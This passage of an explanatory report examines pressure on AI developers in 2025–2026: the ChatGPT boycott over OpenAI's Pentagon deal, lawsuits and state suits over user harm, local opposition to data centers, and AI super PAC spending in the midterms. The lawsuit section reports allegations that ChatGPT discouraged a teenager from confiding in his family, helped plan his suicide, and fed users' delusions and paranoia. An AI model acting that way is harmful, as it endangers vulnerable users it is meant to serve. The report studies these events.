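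QuitGPT's count of its supporters is much larger than the number of people who cancelled. In March it claimed 2.5 million supporters, including anyone who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. A later total of four million relied partly on social media shares, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The organizers estimate that they directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations. They also claim that these cancellations reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but nobody could have observed such a drop because the company's shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

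If each of the 200,000 had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $48 million a year. Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts the company's 2026 revenue target at about $30 billion, so the loss would be 0.16% of it. Alberto also says that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69% to 45% in the year before the campaign took off. Sensor Tower later found that ChatGPT's share of the combined app and web audience first dropped below 50% in March 2026. The boycott may have contributed, but ChatGPT was also losing users to Google's Gemini, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute.

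OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did change. The original terms, given in the company's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics worried about legal surveillance, such as buying Americans' location data from a broker and searching it with AI. On March 2, OpenAI published added language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

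It is unclear how much the new terms achieve. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) noted that the two sides had reportedly not signed them as of March 3, and The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations had raised more doubts about its willingness to refuse the government. The word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that the Pentagon describes as incidental. The published addition also did not change the weapons clause, which stops the models from directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI argues that running the models only in its cloud prevents such use anyway.

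People other than customers also pressed for these changes. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by TechRadar, said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new kinds of legal surveillance. That sounds more like a response to legal criticism than to cancelled subscriptions. Altman, however, was plainly thinking about appearances. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him saying that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Most likely, the whole backlash made OpenAI hurry, while lawyers and staff determined what it fixed. OpenAI also gave up little by making the changes, since it says the Pentagon had never planned to use the models for domestic surveillance.

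The boycott may have had a larger effect by rewarding Anthropic for turning down a powerful customer, which showed other developers that a refusal might bring in users. But the users Anthropic gained came from another advanced AI developer, and their money now helps Anthropic compete. A boycott that directs users to a rival can punish a particular decision by OpenAI, but it doesn't help people who want all the companies to slow down.

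### What families allege and what OpenAI changed

On August 26, 2025, two weeks after paying customers got GPT-4o back, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with the model. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o before Google announced a competing product. If that is true, OpenAI's incentive to beat a competitor clearly conflicted with its users' safety.

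OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court that November. It argued that Raine had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken the company's rules by getting around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The last point only partly helps OpenAI, because it also shows that ChatGPT detected the danger and continued the conversation without acting on it.

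Seven more suits followed on November 6, four over suicides and three by users who say ChatGPT drew them into delusions or a mental health crisis. In December the heirs of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, also sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his paranoid beliefs about her. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

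| Date | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Aug 4, 2025 | Reports of users with delusions | Added reminders to take breaks |
| Aug 26, 2025 | Raine family's suit | Admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations; promised parental controls |
| Sept 11, 2025 | FTC orders seven chatbot companies to explain how they protect minors | |
| Sept 16, 2025 | Raine's father testifies in the Senate | Announced a system to estimate users' ages |
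| Sept 29, 2025 | | Released parental controls |
| Nov 6, 2025 | Seven more private suits | |
| Jan 20, 2026 | | Began estimating users' ages |
| Feb 13, 2026 | | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida's suit | |
| Oct 14, 2026 | Suits by eight state attorneys general | |

The parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and switch off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager may be in danger of self-harm. These controls don't help teenagers whose parents never link an account, and the age estimates were meant to cover more of those cases. OpenAI uses signals such as when someone is active to guess whether they are under 18, and applies stricter settings if it thinks they are. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age with a selfie.

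Judging by the dates, the Raine case probably sped up the parental controls. ChatGPT had been open to teenagers for more than two years without them. OpenAI promised them on the day of the suit and delivered them 34 days later. It had probably started the work earlier, and it was responding to regulators and bad publicity as well as a possible verdict. The states' suits all came after these changes, so they cannot have caused them.

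Customers objected to some of the new restrictions. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, that this made it less enjoyable for many users without such problems, and that the company planned to relax the limits. Those users had a fair complaint, since an adult writing a dark novel does not need the same protection as a child in crisis. OpenAI can try to satisfy both groups by estimating users' ages, but a wrong estimate can leave a vulnerable teenager unprotected or irritate a paying adult.

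### Harm to one user and risk to everyone

Someone who sues over an injury generally has to show that the company was careless or its product defective, that this caused the injury, and that a court can put a value on the loss. The Raines had a better chance of doing this than most people harmed by AI, because they knew which product their son had used and had dated records of his conversations with it. Causation is still hard to prove, as OpenAI's defense shows, but a jury can read the conversations and decide.

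Even among users, lawsuits address only a small part of the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT presumably did not harm most of them and may have helped some. But a family can sue only if it finds the conversations and can bear to make them public.

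A risk spread over the whole population is much harder to take to court. If a developer releases a model that slightly raises the chance of a deadly epidemic, nobody has an injury to show until an epidemic happens, and courts seldom award damages for danger alone. If one does happen, investigators may not be able to trace it to the model, because the records of its use might be on a stolen copy.

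The size of such a disaster also weakens the deterrent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that the developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm to the public is 0.0001 × $10 trillion = $1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most 0.0001 × $500 billion = $50 million. That is a twentieth of the expected harm, and far less than the $500 million that an early release earned in the first worked example. By contrast, a court can make the developer bear the whole cost of an injury to one user, because the developer can afford the full damages.

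Governments can partly get around this problem by suing on behalf of the public. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press reports that the attorneys general accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

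State consumer protection laws often let an attorney general seek penalties for each violation without proving that a particular customer was injured, so a small deception of many people can lead to large penalties. These laws also let a state ask a court to order changes to the product, which a family that only wants compensation might not request.

The FTC has similar powers over deceptive and unfair practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, as part of an investigation begun that summer. A subpoena demands evidence but doesn't accuse a company of wrongdoing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice either. It normally has to obtain an order and can then seek fines if the company breaks it.

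Deception law holds a developer to its own claims. If OpenAI advertises ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and knows otherwise, a state has a case even if no family sues. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by claiming less, without making its models safer. The law against unfair practices can apply even to a company that has made no false claim, but the FTC then has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Such injury is easier to show for a chatbot that talks to children about suicide than for a model that might one day help cause an epidemic.

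## Local opposition to data centers

A town can often refuse permission for a data center before anybody builds it, whereas people who sue an AI developer have to show that its product injured them. AI developers need many such permissions because training a large model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months, and answering users' questions takes more chips. According to MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026), companies design the largest proposed data centers for these two tasks. Some would use more than a gigawatt of electricity, and a gigawatt can supply about a million American homes.

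### Who has to agree

Cities and counties control local land use, so a developer that buys farmland usually has to get it rezoned. The local planning board can also demand an environmental review or design changes. State agencies issue environmental permits, for example for exhaust from backup generators. A utility has to connect the site to the grid, and a state commission usually decides how to split the cost between the data center and other customers. Georgia's voters elect their commission, and in November 2026 they gave Democrats control of it for the first time since 1996 (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

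Many states and cities offer data centers tax breaks. Texas exempts them from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents approved a measure requiring a public vote on tax incentives, according to MultiState.

Refusing permission does not always stop a data center. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) describes Saline, Michigan, which voted against a $16 billion data center. The developer sued, the local government settled, and construction began weeks after the vote.

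### Why people object

In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% were in favor. On a parallel question in the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

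In a separate web survey in April, Gallup asked people why they supported or opposed data centers. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about local quality of life, citing concerns such as traffic or a preference for other uses of the land. About as many mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Objections to AI itself were among the less common reasons. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs.

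Opposition looked weaker in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), at 49% in February and March. But about 30% of respondents said they neither supported nor opposed a local data center, an option Gallup did not offer. By June and July, opposition in the Annenberg survey had risen to 61%.

Annenberg's questions about AI in general showed no such shift. Opposition was also about the same among heavy users of AI (60%) as among people who never used it (64%), although heavy users were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. Together with the reasons Gallup collected, these results suggest that most people object mainly to the data center itself and its effects on their area. Adults under 30 may be an exception, since they were the most opposed (70%) and their concern about AI has grown more than any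 other age group's since 2023.

### Counting the stopped projects

Local opposition has stopped a lot of construction, but estimates of how much vary widely. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) has the most complete count, drawn from public officials, regulatory filings and local news. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a lower figure from the research firm Relae. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts delays as well as cancellations, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's second-quarter results. The 2025 figures come from Fortune and from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

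| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled after local opposition | 25 | Not given (4.7 gigawatts) |
| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled after local opposition | Not given | $260 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped by community pushback | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
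| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

Relae's count gives the clearest evidence that opposition stopped the projects. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects it counted and blocked four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, and some may have had additional reasons, such as trouble getting power.

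Heatmap's total may be too low, because developers have not disclosed the planned investment for about 40% of projects. It may also be too high, because announced sums are only plans, and a developer can propose several sites while expecting to build on one. The $260 billion is not directly comparable to the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to spend in 2026, because spending on the canceled projects would have been spread over several years.

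### Statewide pauses in New York and Texas

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium on data centers in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York then became the first state to impose one. Its legislature passed a bill for a one-year moratorium in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause herself on July 14 (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*).

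Hochul's order stops the state from issuing discretionary environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete, as well as facilities mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Hochul said it would last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline and runs until officials finish a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

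The order does not affect local permits, so towns still decide about smaller projects. In Orangetown, DataBank wanted to add 15 megawatts to a data center, too little for the state's pause to apply. After months of complaints from residents, the planning board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review, the Rockland County Business Journal (2026) reports.

Texas matters more to AI developers than New York does. Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford (2026), in *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*, counted at least 248 planned projects in Texas. One site under construction, Nexus Hubbard, is due to have 6.4 gigawatts, mostly for Anthropic. That is more than half of what data centers waiting for a grid connection in all of New York have requested, which is nearly 12 gigawatts according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data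 Center* (2026). On September 21, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. He lost the election six weeks later to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium.

### The November ballot measures

In the midterm elections on November 3, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centers and went against the industry on 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data center development, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

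More than half of the measures came from citizens' initiatives, so these towns probably had more organized opposition than most. But their voters' opinions may not be unusual, since 76% of voters in a national NBC exit poll said they would oppose a data center in their own community.

Ohio held 21 of the votes. A bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments restricting very large data centers in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Ruddock reports that those in Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each won about 70% of the vote or more. A charter works like a local constitution, so a council cannot repeal the restriction without another public vote.

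A less absolute measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require voters to approve any project costing more than $450 million on the city-owned site of a former General Motors plant. The city council had been considering an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus there (Ballotpedia, 2026). If voters turned down a proposal, any new plan would need another referendum. Developers would therefore have to persuade residents as well as the council.

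In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts. The recall does not cancel the project, but it gives officials in other towns a strong reason to be careful. In California, by contrast, almost half of the people surveyed said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote.

### Concessions and Altman's remarks

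Companies have mostly responded by offering to pay more of the costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the cost of supplying its data centers, to replace more water than they use, and to stop asking for local property tax cuts. In February Anthropic promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need. OpenAI has offered credits for its coding tool, Codex, to eligible students in Ohio, Georgia and Michigan, where it is building data centers (凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼承认民众讨厌数据中心* (2026)).

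The promises about bills and water address complaints people made to Gallup, and a state commission could turn the electricity promises into binding rates. The Codex credits cost OpenAI little and may win it customers, but they don't help a retired couple worried about their water supply.

Altman told Time in August that "clearly" everyone hated data centers, at least for now. He spoke about the opposition again at a conference in California on November 16, nearly two weeks after the elections. *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the way companies build data centers and deal with communities "is not working for people". He sympathized with residents who did not want one nearby, but he still expected companies to build them, because "we have a giant country" with plenty of space. He also said it was "a terrible sales pitch"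 for the industry to offer people cures for cancer and cheaper products in exchange for losing all control over the future.

Altman proposed changing where and how companies build, but did not suggest building less. In August, Osmonbekov (2026) had noted in *'Clearly, people hate data centers'* that OpenAI was still adding multi-gigawatt projects across the United States.

### How much opposition slows AI

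The 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Data centers with a total capacity of nearly six gigawatts opened that year, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Comparing the two figures overstates the opposition's effect, because many of the canceled projects would not have opened for years and some would have failed anyway. The canceled capacity is about 6% of the 82.3 gigawatts that all American data centers will need from utilities in 2026, up 28% in a year, according to an estimate published by S&P Global.

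Companies also fall behind schedule for other reasons. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports a forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data centers due to open in 2026 would be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. If a shortage of chips limits a developer, losing a site may set it back very little, because it can install the same chips elsewhere.

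Most data center projects due in 2027 are already progressing, while plans for 2028 and beyond face more regulatory risk, according to EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026). Dan Ives, a technology analyst known for his optimism about the industry, expects 10% of the 800 to 1,000 planned American data centers never to be built. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned capacity. Much of that capacity will probably still go ahead.

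A simple calculation shows how much such losses could slow AI. Suppose computing capacity would otherwise double every year. If opposition kept it 10% below that path, it would reach any given level about eight weeks late (log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 years). If opposition kept it 45% below, the delay would be about ten months. Both figures are likely too high, because the calculation applies the percentage lost from planned capacity to all capacity, and developers can get more computing out of existing sites by installing newer chips.

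There is little sign so far that opposition has driven projects to other states or countries. *Texas Used to Be 'the Best Place' to Build Data Centers* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers in Texas have had to start seeking residents' permission, which the industry rarely needed before. But relocation would be easy to miss, because if a company cancels a project in one county and proposes a similar one in the next, a tracker of cancellations records only the cancellation. Moves abroad are also hard to attribute to American opposition, since OpenAI had already announced data centers in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025.

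### Restraining buildings and restraining models

Local opposition mainly affects where companies build data centers and who pays for the power and water. A planning board can ask about noise from cooling fans, but it has no authority over how a developer trains or tests its models. Opposition affects those practices only if it makes computing scarce enough to slow the whole industry.

A shortage of that kind would have an advantage over the boycott of ChatGPT, which sent many of its users to Anthropic. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats called for after the election, would hold back every American developer, so none would have to fear that another would build while it waited. But developers that already had large sites would gain an advantage over newcomers, and Chinese developers could keep building. Less computing would not necessarily make models safer either, because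 safety tests also need chips, and a developer short of chips might cut the tests before it cut training.

Some people would welcome a slowdown for its own sake. Majorities in the autumn polls thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down, but Congress had given them no way to vote for that. A ballot measure against a data center is one of the few votes on AI that ordinary people can cast. Altman thinks data centers attract anger partly because they are a physical form of a "broader thing". For those who want a slowdown, a town that blocks a data center over its water use still helps give the public the slower development it says it wants.

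The AI Policy Institute's June survey offers some support for this, because far fewer voters rejected a local data center when it came with AI guardrails. For some voters, opposing a data center seems to be partly a way of objecting to unregulated AI. But the reasons people gave Gallup in their own words were mostly about resources and their surroundings. If those are the main reasons, companies can win many people over by paying for power and water, without slowing down.

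The moratoriums respond to the same local concerns. New York's pause ends when the state finishes its environmental study, and Hinojosa wants a Texas moratorium to last until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Developers could satisfy both states without changing how they test their models.

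## AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

Voters can decide on a data center by itself in a ballot measure, but when they elect a member of Congress, a single vote has to cover AI and every other issue. AI developers, their executives and their investors paid for much of the political spending on AI in the 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs.

### Two networks with different aims

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

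AI donors copied the crypto industry's election strategy, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). Crypto super PACs spent $40 million on Ohio's Senate race in 2024, and the biggest of them, Fairshake, took credit when the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Other politicians could conclude that opposing crypto might end their careers.

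Public First started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it, and supports stronger safeguards. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, who also heads ARI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending this money on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for public education and save other donors' money for campaigns.

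Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and they disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws. Neither campaigned for the slowdown that majorities favored in the autumn polls. Public First's best-known backer is an AI developer.

### Where $79 million went

Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Of that, $50.2 million was meant to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. Her total seems to include several smaller groups, because the two main networks had spent only about $59 million by late October. It leaves out races for governor, such as Florida's, where Leading the Future funded a group supporting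 Byron Donalds (WYSU, 2026).

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by October 30, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The article reports that they spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending, on a single candidate in New York. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

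Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because they realized how unpopular AI had become. This is plausible, but super PACs also have other reasons to prefer safe seats. Backing a certain winner earns goodwill for little money and improves the group's record of victories, and even a few allies in Congress can help stop a bill. Crypto groups have used the same approach since 2024, but they also spent tens of millions of dollars on close general elections in 2026. The AI networks mostly did not, so fear of a backlash probably explains part of their caution.

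### New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, the state legislator who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, attracted $21.3 million when he ran in June's Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Trackers disagree somewhat about the sums. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts spending on Bores's side at $19 million, including money from other super PACs that favor AI safety.

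Leading the Future defeated Bores, the sponsor of a law it disliked, but the winner held much the same views. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He told the two companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

Neither network clearly changed the result. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and he had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. But a super PAC can also spend on one race to influence politicians elsewhere. White told NPR that a junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that a major aim of these groups was to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

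A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI safety bill could conclude from Bores's defeat that the industry may spend $8 million to keep her out of Congress, but that the bill's supporters may spend twice as much to help her. Without Public First's spending, she would have seen only the threat, so the money may have protected future bills even though the group's candidate lost. Carson made a similar argument in an article on Encode AI's website, calling the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He also said that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. He had an obvious reason to present a $15 million loss favorably, and OpenAI could have had other reasons to step back.

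### South Carolina's Senate race

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan calls this the industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the sum was nearly $4.1 million and that some of it went to Graham's primary runoff.

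Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews evidently thought a connection with data centers would hurt Graham, and the industry's money may have made the accusation more believable. The nickname does not show how many votes the accusation changed.

### Did voters punish the industry?

Many commentators thought that voters had turned on AI. *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) said that voters had fought back against tech oligarchs. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) said that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

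However, the Republicans Public First backed also did badly. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side lost. The races below come mainly from White's election-night list.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Lost |
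| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Won |

If voters had mainly been punishing opposition to AI rules, the Republicans whom Public First supported should have done better than those whom Leading the Future supported. No such difference is obvious, though there were too few close races to measure one. Marques lost even though Alabama had redrawn his district to favor Republicans. Voters angry about AI might not have distinguished between the two networks, so these results cannot rule out a vote against the whole industry.

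The crypto industry is a useful comparison because it faced the same national swing without the same public anger over data centers. Its super PACs spent more than $170 million, and *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes election night as an enormous loss for them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side lost three of the four competitive general elections it spent in. Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio despite $64 million of crypto money. Since both industries backed losing Republicans, the most likely explanation is that it was a bad year for Republicans.

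Voters also had little chance to judge what the AI networks stood for. Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, reports that the networks' television and digital ads largely avoided AI. In Texas, for example, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad for a House candidate, Chris Gober. The ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026), so a viewer could dislike it without rejecting AI.

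### What the exit polls show

Surveys of people who had just voted give more direct evidence. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Reason magazine's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes further, saying that a majority called data centers a top issue. A voter can name several major factors, but the AP Voter Poll asked for the single most important issue facing the country. About four in ten voters named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). PBS News reports that the poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error is very unlikely to have affected the order.

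CBS also found that most opponents of a local data center voted for Democrats. It took this as evidence that the opposition had benefited Democrats, but the same pattern could appear if data centers changed no votes. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 52 choose the Democrat and 48 the Republican, all for reasons unrelated to AI. If 45 of the Democrat's voters and 31 of the Republican's oppose a local data center, the Democrat wins 45 of the 76 opponents, or 59%. CBS also found that Republicans who opposed data centers still mostly voted Republican, which suggests that the issue changed few of their votes.

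The Ohio results have a similar problem. CBS News (2026) found that Brown won among voters who opposed data centers and among those who thought the economy was bad. Many people probably belonged to both groups, since someone struggling with an electricity bill has reason to resent both the economy and the data center blamed for raising it. A better test would compare the drop in Republican support in places with a disputed data center to the drop in similar places without one.

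In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) reviewed three Election Day surveys and concluded that the election was about affordability, with data centers as the visible part of that issue, and "wasn't an AI election." This reading fits the polls better than Reason's. Under it, data centers may still have helped some Democrats by giving them a local example of a national complaint.

The strongest evidence for such help comes from races for governor. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won governorships long held by Republicans in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies are building many data centers. But a national swing toward Democrats could explain much of this, since they also won a Republican-held Senate seat in Kansas.

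Democrats may have gained a more lasting advantage on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a poll in which battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. In September, AP-NORC had found the parties almost level on AI in general. The gap may exaggerate the change, because an advocacy group, Climate Power, released the later poll, and people who have just voted for a party tend to favor it on most subjects.

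### What the campaigns said about AI

Candidates and their parties were more willing to talk about technology in their ads than the AI super PACs were. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about what it calls "tech accountability" in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. The ads came from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, searched broadcast captions and online ad libraries for ads that ran between July 1 and October 30.

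The title of the group's report is misleading, because the search terms it lists include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" but not "AI". An ad about social media could therefore put a race on the list. One minor online ad could also do so, since the group counted races rather than money. But the search left out some stations and all streaming television, so it probably missed some races.

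The ads most often blamed technology companies for the cost of living or accused Republicans of doing the companies favors in return for money. Mary Peltola, the Democrat in Alaska's Senate race, said data centers were raising people's bills. Other ads called for a pause on data centers, warned about AI's dangers or attacked the use of AI to deny people health coverage.

The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the subjects they choose are evidence of what works. This is reasonable, particularly since the group found only two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. But some estimates put spending on these ads at $60 million, which is at most 1.5% of the more than $4 billion that campaigns and outside groups spent on advertising in House and Senate races. The $60 million also includes ads in races for governor.

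A few candidates campaigned on AI itself. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called it the most important issue of the election and tied it to jobs and affordability. He proposed a new cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. He won, even though a conservative AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, had spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent. His victory suggests that a candidate can propose very strict AI rules without ruining a statewide campaign, though it does not prove that his AI policies gained him votes.

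### Leicht's case against raising the issue

Many supporters of AI regulation want voters to give the issue higher priority because they expect politicians would then adopt what the public wants. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that they are likely to be disappointed. He expects that once part of AI policy becomes a leading political issue, it will follow broader moods rather than the merits of each proposal.

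Leicht begins by arguing that it is hard to see what AI is doing. Its benefits, such as faster growth, spread thinly across the economy, and few people will credit AI with them. Layoffs are easier to see, and people may blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. The dangers that worry him most, such as help with biological weapons, may give little warning before they cause harm. Public anger could therefore rise or fall without any change in how dangerous AI is.

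Politicians fit AI into arguments they were already making. Critics of corporations present it as corporate greed, and critics of social media companies present it as those companies' latest offense. Support for AI rules then depends on how convincing people find the connection and how angry they are about the underlying problem. For example, if inflation fell, support for restraining AI could fall with it, even if the models had become more dangerous.

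The 2026 ads fit this account well. Most blamed data centers for high bills or presented them as evidence of corruption, and neither complaint helps Congress decide how to test a model. The legislation Democrats proposed in the weeks after the election is a partial counterexample, because it contains detailed rules for evaluating models. But AI still ranks well below the cost of living as a concern, so Leicht's prediction has not had a full test.

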